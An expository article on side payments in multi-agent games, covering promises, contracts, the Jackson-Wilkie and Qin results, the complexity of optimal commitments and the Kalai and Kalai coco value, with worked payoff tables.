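# Side payments and the cooperative-competitive (coco) value in multi-agent games

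## What is a side payment, and when can one change behaviour?

A side payment is a transfer of reward from one player to another, in addition to the rewards from the game itself. Side payments can make cooperation worthwhile for players whose interests partly conflict. Kalai and Kalai (2011) give a very small example, the Sacrifice game, in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. Only one player has a choice. If she declines to sacrifice, both players get 0. If she sacrifices, she loses 1 and the other player gains 3.

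A player who cares only about her own reward declines, and the pair miss out on a total gain of 2. Suppose the other player promises to pay her 2 if she sacrifices. She ends up with −1 + 2 = 1, he ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, and both do better than if she had declined. Any payment between 1 and 3 would also benefit both, since it more than covers her loss and still leaves him with a gain. Kalai and Kalai get the figure of 2 from a general rule, the cooperative-competitive value or coco value, which splits the best total the players can reach and then adjusts the split for the strength of each player's position.

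The promise in this example is conditional, since he pays only if she sacrifices, and binding, since someone outside the game, such as a court, will make him pay. Both features are necessary here. If he gives her the 2 in advance unconditionally, she can keep it and still decline to sacrifice. If he only says he will pay later, then once she has sacrificed, he has 3 and gains nothing by giving up 2. She can foresee this, so she declines.

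### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Formally, a game consists of two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A player's payoff function assigns a number to every combination of strategies, representing how much that player values the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the result may be money, winning, or feeling guilty. When all players choose at the same time and play only once, a table of payoffs describes the whole game, which game theorists call a normal-form game.

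Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, present a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known normal-form game, in which two people can each contribute one unit of a public good that both will enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them, a second is worth another 3 to each, and contributing costs the contributor 5. Contributing counts as cooperating, and not contributing counts as defecting. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's number first.

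| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The row player does better by defecting, whatever the column player does. Defecting gives 4 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. A strategy is strictly dominant if it always does better than every alternative, and weakly dominant if it is never worse and sometimes better. The column player has the same payoffs, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

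Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have no dominant strategies, but John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which choose at random with fixed probabilities. Some games have several. However, players who adjust their behaviour step by step may not reach one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of requirements can be relied on to reach an equilibrium in every game.

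Whether a side payment can benefit both players depends on how much their interests conflict. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the total payoff is always the same and no binding deal can leave both players better off. The important quantity in such a game is the minimax value, the amount a player can guarantee against the best opposing play. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can guarantee more, so the minimax value is 0.

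More generally, let the matrix A hold one player's payoffs, and let p be that player's mixed strategy and q the opponent's. The minimax value is the maximum over p of the minimum over q of pᵀAq. Taking the minimum and maximum in the opposite order gives the same number, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* dates to 1928. So it doesn't matter which player reveals a mixed strategy first.

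Team games are at the other extreme. All players receive the same payoff and only have to find the best joint action. Most situations lie between the two extremes, and game theorists call them general-sum games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is one example, the total payoff is 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperation therefore produces a surplus worth paying for, but the players' interests conflict over who should give up some payoff to produce it.

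### Games with a future

A normal-form game ends after one round of choices. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 to cover situations in which today's actions change what is possible tomorrow. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game, which computer scientists often call a Markov game, moves between states. In each state the players act simultaneously, and their joint action determines their immediate rewards and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley's model was zero-sum, and later work extended it to general-sum games with any number of players.

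One example is Cleanup, a small simulated world that researchers use to test learning agents. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a game in which agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing. The state includes how dirty the river is, so an agent that cleans now improves later states for everybody, including agents that never clean.

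Players in these games usually discount later rewards, giving them less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If γ = 0, only the present step counts. The continuation value is the discounted reward that a player expects from the next state onwards, so an action is worth its immediate reward plus its continuation value. A payment for an action has to cover what the player loses in both parts combined. A player may therefore need a payment even for an action that doesn't reduce the immediate reward, if it leads to a worse state.

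### Four kinds of transfer

People use "side payment" for arrangements with quite different effects. Two things separate them: what the transfer depends on, and whose agreement it needs.

| Transfer | What it depends on | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional gift | Nothing | The giver |
| Payment for another's action | What the recipient does | The payer |
| Payment for a joint outcome | What all the players do | The payer |
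| Contract | Whatever its terms specify | Every party |

Unconditional gifts are the side payments least able to change behaviour. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) analyses normal-form games in which every player chooses an ordinary action and may also give away some reward for the others to share equally. Giving is strictly dominated, because a player who gives g would have been g better off keeping it, whatever everyone else does. The gift also adds the same amount to the recipient's payoff for every action the recipient might take, so it doesn't change how the recipient ranks those actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who has just received 2 still gains by defecting. The pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomising) are therefore the same as before, with nobody giving anything. Repetition changes this, as Wang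 and colleagues point out, because a player can then make its later behaviour depend on whether a gift arrived, so the gift is in effect conditional.

A payment for another player's action does change the ranking. Jackson and Wilkie show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma above. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3, so the cooperator can afford to offer between 2 and 3 for cooperation. Suppose each player promises the other exactly 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and both still get 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 + 2 = 1 and the defector gets 4 − 2 = 2. Cooperation is now weakly dominant, and a payment slightly above 2 would make it strictly dominant.

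Both players must make promises to reach mutual cooperation. If only the column player promises a payment, of 2.5, the row player cooperates but the column player still defects, because the promise doesn't change the column player's own incentive to defect. Each player then gets 1.5, which is well above 0 but less than the 2 each would get from mutual cooperation.

A side payment can depend on the payer's own action as well as the recipient's, so a promise can change behaviour without the payer having to pay anything. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, so the players could end up both choosing B. The row player can prevent this by promising to pay the column player 2 if the row player chooses B and the column player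 chooses A. The column player then gets 2 from choosing A whatever the row player does, and at most 1 from choosing B. So the column player chooses A, the row player's best reply is A, and the payment is never made.

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, a player can make a promise without anyone else's consent. This is reasonable because a promiser can only give away its own reward, and a recipient who dislikes the effect can cancel it by promising the same amount back. A contract, the remaining kind of transfer, can charge everyone who signs, so everyone has to accept it first. Christoffersen and colleagues formally define a contract as a schedule of transfers that may depend on the state and on all the players' actions. The transfers sum to zero across the players, and if any player refuses the contract, the original game stays in force.

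They illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector pays the other player a fine. For the payoffs used here, a fine of 2.5 is enough to make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. If exactly one player defects, both end up with 1.5, so cooperating gives 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players would accept the contract, since signing leads to 2 each and refusing leads to 0 each. Two separate promises to pay 2.5 for the other's cooperation would give the same payoffs, but one player could then be bound while the other is not, which the contract's acceptance rule prevents.

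Some contracts prescribe actions instead of transfers, but these are less flexible. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that actions can be harder to specify and enforce than payments. Christoffersen and colleagues also point out that in Cleanup, no self-interested agent would agree to clean the river while others eat the apples unless it got something in return.

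### What has to hold

Most of the theory of side payments rests on three assumptions: transferable utility, observable actions and enforcement.

Transferable utility means that reward can pass between players one for one, so a payment of 2 lowers the payer's reward by 2 and raises the recipient's by 2. Money approximates this well when the sums are modest, but less well when players are averse to risk or when one values an extra dollar much more than the other does. Suppose that in the Sacrifice game each unit the payer gives up is worth only a quarter of a unit to the recipient. Even his whole gain of 3 would then be worth only 0.75 to her, less than the 1 she loses, so no payment could leave both players better off.

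Sometimes players can make binding agreements but cannot transfer reward. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, consider two hot-dog vendors, each choosing between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The beach is the dominant choice for both, and they earn $300 and $100 there. The best total, $680, requires vendor 1 to have the beach alone, which leaves vendor 2 with $80 at the airport. With side payments, vendor 1 could pay vendor 2 to go to the airport, since vendor 1 gains $300 from the change and vendor 2 loses only $20. Without them, the vendors can still agree to toss a coin for the beach, which Nash's bargaining theory recommends in this case. They then average $420 and $140. Their combined $560 is more than the $400 they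 earn by competing, but $120 less than the best total.

Actions must be observable because a payment can depend only on what somebody can check. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a third party such as a court sees every action. If nobody can tell a sacrifice from a refusal, the payment must be the same in both cases, so it is an unconditional gift. If observation is merely imperfect, payments can still work but must be larger. Suppose the court recognises a real sacrifice nine times in ten, and wrongly reports one in ten times when the player declined. Sacrificing then raises the player's chance of payment by only 0.8, so the promised sum must exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25 instead of 1. With several players, it can also be hard to know whom to charge. In Cleanup, a dirty river shows that somebody failed to clean it but not who, so a contract that fines the culprit needs a record of who did what, or a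 state that makes the culprit plain.

Enforcement matters because the payment comes after the action. Once the action is over, an unenforced payment is a gift again, so Wang and colleagues' dominance argument applies and the payer does better by keeping the money. A player who foresees this will not act on the promise, and both sides lose, even if the payer would have been glad to be bound. Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, a bond lodged with a third party and the courts as possible remedies, but do not model any of them. The problem cannot arise in Christoffersen and colleagues' simulations, because an accepted contract directly changes the agents' rewards. Outside a simulation, a promise can be self-enforcing if the players expect to deal with each other again and would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now.

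## Do self-interested players promise the payments that would make them cooperate?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation becomes worthwhile for both players if each promises the other 2. But a self-interested player will choose the promise that brings her the most, even if a different promise would bring the pair more.

Jackson and Wilkie found that self-interested players often fail to reach an efficient outcome in a formal model of promised payments, even though the players know everything about the game, can promise whatever they like at no cost, and have to keep their promises. With transferable utility, an efficient outcome is one that gives the players the largest possible total. The finding limits a well-known argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960, which the model formalizes, that people whose actions affect each other will agree on an efficient outcome if property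 rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

### Promises as moves

Their model has two stages. In the first, all players simultaneously announce promises. A promise is a schedule that states, for every combination of actions in the game, how much the promiser will pay each of the other players. The amounts can't be negative, but they have no upper limit. In the second stage the players, having seen all the announcements, choose their actions. If they choose the combination x, player i receives

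Uᵢ = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ (tⱼᵢ(x) − tᵢⱼ(x)),

where vᵢ(x) is the payoff from the original game, tⱼᵢ(x) is what player j promised i for that combination, and tᵢⱼ(x) is what i promised j.

Jackson and Wilkie look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which the players' second-stage choices form a Nash equilibrium after every possible set of announcements, including those nobody makes. So a player considering a different promise expects everyone to respond to it in their own interest.

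With the two promises of 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

As before, cooperating is a best reply to either action. However, the row player can do better by changing her promise. Suppose the column player's promise of 2 stands, and she promises him 2.1 if both cooperate and 1.1 if he cooperates while she defects. The payoffs are then:

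| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1.9, 2.1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does strictly better by cooperating, whatever the row player does. Since he will cooperate, she defects and gets 2.9 instead of 2. He gets 0.1, and their total falls from 4 to 3. By lowering the promised payments towards 2 and 1, she can get as close to 3 as she likes. She never pays the 2.1, which she promises only to make cooperating his better choice if she cooperates too.

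Jackson and Wilkie also describe a simpler promise that has the same result. The row player offers slightly over 1 for every unit of the public good that anyone contributes, including herself. She then always prefers to defect, and the column player's best reply is to contribute. They point out that donors to public radio often make this kind of offer, promising to match any contribution rather than only other people's.

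### What a player could get by promising alone

The column player can change his promise in the same way, so each of them has a reason to abandon the pair of promises that would produce cooperation. To find out when this happens in general, Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff. It is what the player could get if nobody else could promise anything:

uᵢˢ = sup over tᵢ of [min over the equilibria that follow tᵢ of player i's expected payoff].

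The minimum means that if a promise leaves several equilibria, the player counts only on her payoff in the worst one. "Sup" means the highest payoff she can reach or approach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the solo payoff is 3 for each player. A player who promises the other slightly over 1 for cooperating, and then defects herself, gets 4 minus that payment, or just under 3.

A player can secure her solo payoff even when the other player makes promises, because she can cancel them. She promises to pay back whatever he has promised her, in the same circumstances, and adds the promise she would have made alone. The resulting game is the same as if he had promised nothing. So in any equilibrium with fixed promises, each player must get at least the solo payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the solo payoffs add up to 3 + 3 = 6, but the highest available total is 4, so no fixed pair of promises is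 stable. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that the only equilibria are ones in which players choose their promises at random, and that these equilibria are inefficient.

Under their theorem for two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives if and only if it gives each player at least the solo payoff. Surviving means that the players can still reach it with the same payoffs once promises are possible. The cancelling argument shows why the condition is necessary. It is sufficient because the players can promise nothing. If one of them deviates by announcing a promise, they can play whichever equilibrium of the resulting game is worst for the deviator, who then gets no more than the solo payoff.

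Promises of payment lead to better outcomes in some games. In the earlier game, two players get 2 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. Each player's solo payoff is 2, so when players can promise payments, both choosing A remains an equilibrium but both choosing B does not.

In other games, promises destroy a good outcome that the players could have reached without them. Jackson and Wilkie give this example:

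| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

(Up, Left) is an efficient equilibrium, but the row player prefers (Middle, Centre). She can get it by promising to pay the column player for choosing Centre: 2.1 if she plays Up, 0.1 if she plays Middle, and 3.1 if she plays Down. Centre is then his best action in every row, so she plays Middle and pays only 0.1. Both solo payoffs are 3 and no cell's payoffs add up to 6, so no equilibrium of the original game survives.

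Jackson and Wilkie find that promises lead to efficiency in some versions of price competition between firms and of the tragedy of the commons, but not in voluntary contributions to a public good or in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities. The inefficiency arises because each player uses promises to influence what the others do, and the promises that do this best often don't maximise the total payoff. Most economic explanations of failed bargaining rely instead on hidden information or the cost of writing contracts, neither of which is the cause here.

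The exact timing matters less. Jackson and Wilkie expect inefficiency with other timings too, though which player does better would change. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when two players take turns making binding offers, they can achieve more of one type of efficiency than with simultaneous announcements.

### A third player

The cancelling argument works only with two players. Suppose a player promises to pay 100 if he departs from a certain action. With two players, the 100 goes to the other player, so she can offer to refund it at no cost to herself and then bribe him as before. With three players, he can promise 100 to each of the other two. Either of them who wants him to depart must now make up his loss of 200, but receives only 100 of it.

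If all players make promises like these, with large enough sums, they can protect any pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game. That includes the efficient equilibrium in a game like the three-by-three example, but also inefficient ones, such as an equilibrium in which nobody contributes to a public good.

Jackson and Wilkie regard their results for three or more players as closer to those of Kalai and Samet, who showed in 1985 that players voting on a binding plan reach an efficient one if the vote must be unanimous and there are enough rounds. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, efficiency is easier to attain with three players than with two, although one might expect the opposite because larger groups are harder to organise.

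### Limiting what players can promise

The row player gained by switching to a promise that depended on her own action as well as the column player's. Some designs don't allow such promises. The best known is Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, from *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (1994), which is meant for cases where the players know each other's payoffs but a regulator doesn't.

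In the general two-player version, each player announces how much both players should receive for cooperating. The other player's announcements determine what a player receives and what she pays. She also pays a fine if the two players announce different rewards for her. She therefore can't raise her reward by naming a higher number, and her announcements affect her mainly by changing what the other player does.

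Varian proposed a simpler scheme for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player names only the sum she will pay for the other's cooperation. In the game used here, promises of 2 each can be stable. Suppose the column player offers only 1.5 while the row player still offers 2. In one equilibrium, the row player then defects and the column player cooperates, with payoffs of 2 and 1. If the column player expects that equilibrium, offering less lowers his payoff by 1. If he offers more than 2, he only pays more for cooperation he would have had anyway.

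This stability depends on which equilibrium he expects. After the offer of 1.5, there is also an equilibrium in which she cooperates and he defects, which gives him 2.5. If he expected that equilibrium, he would make the low offer.

Ziss showed in 1997 that in some Prisoner's Dilemmas the efficient outcome is not a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome of Varian's mechanism, so no expectations will support cooperation. One cause is the response to a low offer. In the example, the column player is willing to cooperate alone because the promised 2 exceeds the 1 he loses by doing so. If he lost more than he was promised, he would defect instead, and the outcome that deters him from offering too little would disappear. The mechanism may still be useful in practice, since Andreoni and Varian found support for it in a laboratory experiment in 1999.

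Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, works out which promises can support cooperation in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. He considers rewards like Varian's, and also penalties, where each player promises to pay the other if she defects while the other cooperates. Write Gᵢ for what player i gains by defecting against a cooperator, Lᵢ for what she loses by cooperating against a defector, and Hᵢ for the penalty she promises. Let Rⱼ be the other player's payoff from mutual cooperation and Sⱼ his payoff from cooperating alone. Penalties can induce cooperation if and only if, for both players,

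- Gᵢ ≤ Hᵢ ≤ Rⱼ − Sⱼ, and
- if Lᵢ < Gⱼ, then also Lⱼ ≤ Hᵢ ≤ Gᵢ.

The penalty must be at least Gᵢ to remove the player's gain from defecting. If it were above Rⱼ − Sⱼ, the other player would rather be cheated and compensated than have both players cooperate.

The remaining condition stops a player from promising a penalty so large that the other can exploit her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, G = 2, L = 1 and R − S = 3, so the conditions allow only a penalty of 2. Suppose the row player promised 2.5. The column player could then promise 1.5. The row player would cooperate whatever he did, because defecting against a cooperator would give her only 1.5, and cooperating against a defector would give her −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. He would defect and keep 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The contract described earlier avoided this by binding both players or neither.

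In other games, a much wider range of penalties can support cooperation. In one of Qin's examples, each player gains only 2 by defecting against a cooperator, but the players lose 6 and 7, respectively, by cooperating against a defector. Any pair of penalties between 2 and 9 can then support cooperation.

If a player has to pay her penalty whenever she defects, even when the other player also defects, the condition becomes Gᵢ ≤ Hᵢ ≤ min(Lᵢ, Rⱼ − Pⱼ), where Pⱼ is the other player's payoff from mutual defection. In the game used here, the penalty would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, so no penalty works. The harsher rule gives a player more reason to cooperate with a defector, which the other player can exploit.

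Qin relates the basic limits to contract law. The lower limit, Gᵢ, equals a disgorgement remedy, which takes away the profit from breaking an agreement. The upper limit, Rⱼ − Sⱼ, equals an expectation remedy, which leaves the victim as well off as if the agreement had been kept. Common-law courts generally refuse to enforce agreed penalties that exceed the actual harm. Since no penalty above the harm can support cooperation in Qin's model, that refusal wouldn't prevent players from cooperating.

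For rewards to work, each player must offer enough to make the other willing to cooperate with a cooperator. But she mustn't offer so much that she would rather have the other defect, or that she prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation after the payments. Prisoner's Dilemmas therefore fall into four classes: those where penalties and rewards can both get self-interested players to cooperate, those where only penalties can, those where only rewards can, and those where neither can.

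### Requiring consent

Contracts also prevent one-sided manipulation, because every player must accept them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that if an outcome is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the original game, a contract can support it in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome. The result, which also covers three other ways of supporting cooperation, shows that a good equilibrium exists, but there may also be bad ones. The paper notes that only some contract designs rule out total payoffs below the maximum.

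When contracts require consent, players can also stay out of the negotiations. In *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), Paltseva and Ellingsen model compulsory and voluntary contract negotiations among players who have the right to take any action. With two players, all the equilibria that they class as consistent are efficient in both cases. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations all of these equilibria are inefficient. In particular, players tend to provide too little of a public good, because some of them strategically abstain from the negotiations.

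A player can gain by staying out of the negotiations. Suppose each of three people can contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5, and each unit is worth 3 to everyone. Nobody contributes alone, since 3 is less than 5. If all three contribute, each gets 9 − 5 = 4. If one of them stays away from the negotiations, the other two still gain from an agreement, because each unit is worth 6 to the pair. They both contribute and get 6 − 5 = 1 each, while the absentee gets 6 instead of 4.

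No division of the gains would make all three attend, because each would need at least 6, or 18 in total, and only 12 is available. This problem doesn't arise with two players, because if one stays away, the other has nobody to make an agreement with.

Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest changing who owns the actions. If an action requires an asset, such as a boat or a piece of land, a group could own the asset collectively. An individual could then no longer stay out of the agreement and still decide alone how to use the asset. Their position is less favourable to the Coase theorem than Jackson and Wilkie's results for larger groups, because adding players protects good equilibria when promises are unilateral, but lets players free-ride on an agreement among others when contracts need consent and players can stay out of the negotiations.

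### Promises that nobody has to pay

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied promises made by an outside party rather than by the players. The outsider wants to influence the game and can promise payments, but can't forbid any action. They called this problem k-implementation, where k is the amount the outsider has to pay when the players behave as intended. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, point out that this approach assumes very little about the players, who might choose any strategy that isn't dominated. The promise therefore has to make the intended action better than the alternatives without relying on players to predict each other correctly.

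Sometimes k is zero. In the earlier game of choosing A or B, suppose an outsider promises each player 2 for choosing A when the other chooses B. Choosing A now gives a player 2 whatever the other does, while choosing B gives 0 if the other chooses A and 1 if the other chooses B. Both players therefore choose A, and the outsider pays nothing.

The same method works for any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The outsider promises each player a large sum for doing her part when somebody else fails to do theirs. If everyone else does their part, she has no reason to deviate, because the outcome is an equilibrium. If somebody doesn't, the promised sum is large enough that doing her part is still her best choice. Everyone therefore does their part and the outsider never has to spend the money, but the players must believe that the outsider could and would pay.

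This power can be used for harm. An outsider who wanted both players to choose B could promise each of them 3 for choosing B when the other chooses A, and would also pay nothing.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the outsider has to pay for it. Each player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so the outsider must pay each of them at least 2, for a total of at least 4. The players' own promises of 2 to each other cancelled out, but here the money has to come from outside.

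### Finding the best promise

A player who can make promises has to work out which promise is best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study how hard this is when one player, the leader, moves first and can commit to both a strategy and payments that depend on the outcome. The other players, the followers, see her commitment and respond.

Their opening example shows how a leader can use the two kinds of commitment together. The leader chooses the column, and her payoff comes first:

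| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the leader gets 0. She wants him to play Left, but if she always plays Bottom, she has to pay him 2 to do so, which uses up her whole gain. Sometimes playing Top makes Middle less attractive, but that alone can't make Left better than Right. So she commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promises to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Every action now gives the follower an average of 2/3, so he has no reason to refuse Left, and a slightly larger payment would make him strictly prefer it. The leader's average payoff is −1/3 + (2 − 1) × 2/3 = 1/3.

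With two players and a leader who commits to a single action, the leader's best promise is easy to compute. For each outcome, she needs to offer the follower his payoff from his best alternative minus his payoff from the action she wants. She subtracts this payment from her own payoff and picks the outcome that leaves her with the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if she cooperates, she has to pay the follower 2 to cooperate too, which leaves her with 0. If she defects, she has to pay him only 1, which leaves her with 3. She therefore commits to defecting and pays 1, which gives her the solo payoff that Jackson and Wilkie calculate, but the result is inefficient.

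With more players the problem can become NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem "fast", meaning in time at most polynomial in the size of the input (here, the game), and most computer scientists think none exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main results are as follows.

| Setting | Leader commits to one action | Leader may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | Fast | Fast |
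| Three players, only the leader commits | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Three players, committing in turn | Fast | NP-hard |
| Any number, with private recommendations | Fast | Fast |

When only the leader commits, the problem is hard because the followers still play a game with each other, and the leader has to find the equilibrium of that game that is best for her. It is hard even if she has only one action.

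If three players commit in turn to single actions, promises that never have to be paid make the problem easier. The leader can promise the third player an enormous sum for hurting the second player if the second player disobeys. The second player then obeys, so the leader never pays. Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave the case of more than three players open.

Private recommendations make the leader's problem easier to solve. The leader commits to a probability for each combination of actions, draws one combination, and privately tells each follower which action to take, promising a payment for following the recommendation. She no longer has to search for an equilibrium among the followers. She chooses the probabilities and payments together so that nobody gains by disobeying. Linear programming, a standard method, solves this problem quickly for any number of players.

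Even with two players, finding the best payments is NP-hard under standard assumptions if the leader doesn't know which of several possible payoff functions the follower has. This holds whether or not she can send recommendations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove it by showing that the leader's problem includes the problem of a seller setting prices for a customer who wants only one item and whose tastes are unknown. A larger payment persuades more types of follower, but the leader also pays it to types who would have accepted less.

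The leader has a powerful position in these calculations because nobody can cancel her promise with another. In the Sacrifice game, if the player who benefits is the leader, he pays 1, or very slightly more, and keeps nearly the whole gain of 2. If the player who makes the sacrifice could instead propose a contract that the other player had to accept or refuse, she could ask for almost 3 and keep nearly the whole gain. Kalai and Kalai observe that games with contracts and voluntary commitments generally have large sets of equilibria. They argue that game theory should therefore recommend one of them, and they propose the coco value.

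## How large should the payment be? The coco value

In the Sacrifice game, any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both players better off. The player receiving the payment wants it to be close to 3, the player making it wants it to be close to 1, and self-interest alone doesn't determine the amount. The same problem comes up in almost any game where side payments are useful, because once the players know which joint action has the highest total payoff, they can use payments to divide that total however they like.

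An equal division is the obvious proposal, but it ignores how well each player could do without a deal. Kalai and Kalai work through a case with two hot-dog vendors, whose sales and profits differ from those of the vendors described earlier. Each day there is demand for 40 hot dogs at the airport and 100 at the beach. The vendors choose their locations at the same time. A vendor who has a place alone meets all the demand there, and two vendors in the same place split the sales equally. Vendor 1 makes $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 makes $2, which leads to these profits, with vendor 1's first:

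| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The beach is the dominant choice for both vendors, so without a deal they both go there, and vendor 1 earns 50 and vendor 2 earns 100. The best total is 240, with vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 alone at the beach. Vendor 1 loses 10 by moving to the airport and vendor 2 gains 100, so any payment from vendor 2 to vendor 1 between 10 and 100 would benefit both. Splitting the 240 equally would require a payment of 80. Vendor 1 would then be 70 better off than without a deal and vendor 2 only 20 better off, although vendor 2 has the more profitable business. Kalai and Kalai recommend a payment of 55.

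### Splitting the game into two parts

Their method starts from a piece of arithmetic. Any two numbers are equal to their average plus or minus half the difference between them. If A is the table of player 1's payoffs and B is the table of player 2's, then in every cell

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2,

B = (A + B)/2 + (B − A)/2.

The term (A + B)/2 is the same for both players, so it describes a team game. The other two terms add up to zero, so they describe a zero-sum game. Every two-player game is therefore the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game. For the vendors, the two parts are as follows.

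| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits | Team part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | −10, 10 |
| Airport | Beach | 40, 200 | 120, 120 | −80, 80 |
| Beach | Airport | 100, 80 | 90, 90 | 10, −10 |
| Beach | Beach | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | −25, 25 |

Neither part is hard to solve on its own: the solution of the team game is its best cell, and the solution of the zero-sum game is its minimax value. The coco value is the sum of the two:

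coco₁ = ½ max(A + B) + minimax((A − B)/2),

coco₂ = ½ max(A + B) − minimax((A − B)/2).

Here max(A + B) is the team optimum, the largest total payoff in any cell, and minimax((A − B)/2) is player 1's relative advantage. The relative advantage appears with opposite signs in the two players' coco values, so the values always add up to the team optimum.

The best cell in the team part gives each vendor 120. In the competitive part, vendor 1 does better at the beach whatever vendor 2 does, since 10 is better than −10 and −25 is better than −80. Vendor 2's best reply is also the beach, so vendor 1's relative advantage is −25. The coco values are therefore 120 − 25 = 95 for vendor 1 and 120 + 25 = 145 for vendor 2.

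To reach these values, vendor 1 goes to the airport and earns 40, while vendor 2 goes to the beach, earns 200, and pays 55 to vendor 1. One can think of this payment as two transfers. Vendor 2 first pays 80, which leaves both with 120, and vendor 1 then pays back 25 to compensate vendor 2 for agreeing to equal payoffs. The competitive part is a hypothetical contest in which each vendor tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, and it is used only to calculate the 25.

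Kalai and Kalai compare this to some business partnerships, in which the partners share the profits equally after agreeing on a fixed payment to the one who brings more to the venture. If the vendors did this, vendor 1 would owe the 25 whatever happened at the two locations. Each vendor's income would then rise with the total, so both would want to maximize it.

### What the formula does in other games

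In the Sacrifice game, if she declines, both players get 0 in both parts. If she sacrifices, each player gets 1 in the team part, while in the competitive part she gets −2 and he gets 2. The best team payoff is 1. She can keep the competitive part at 0 by declining, so neither player has a relative advantage. The coco value is therefore 1 for each player, and he has to pay her 2 after she sacrifices to reach it.

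The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, so neither player has a relative advantage there either. The coco value gives each player 2, which they get by cooperating, with no net payment.

The coco value agrees with the standard solutions for purely cooperative and purely competitive games. If the players' payoffs are identical in every cell, the competitive part is zero and the coco value is the best payoff available. If the game is zero-sum, the team part is zero and the coco value is the minimax value.

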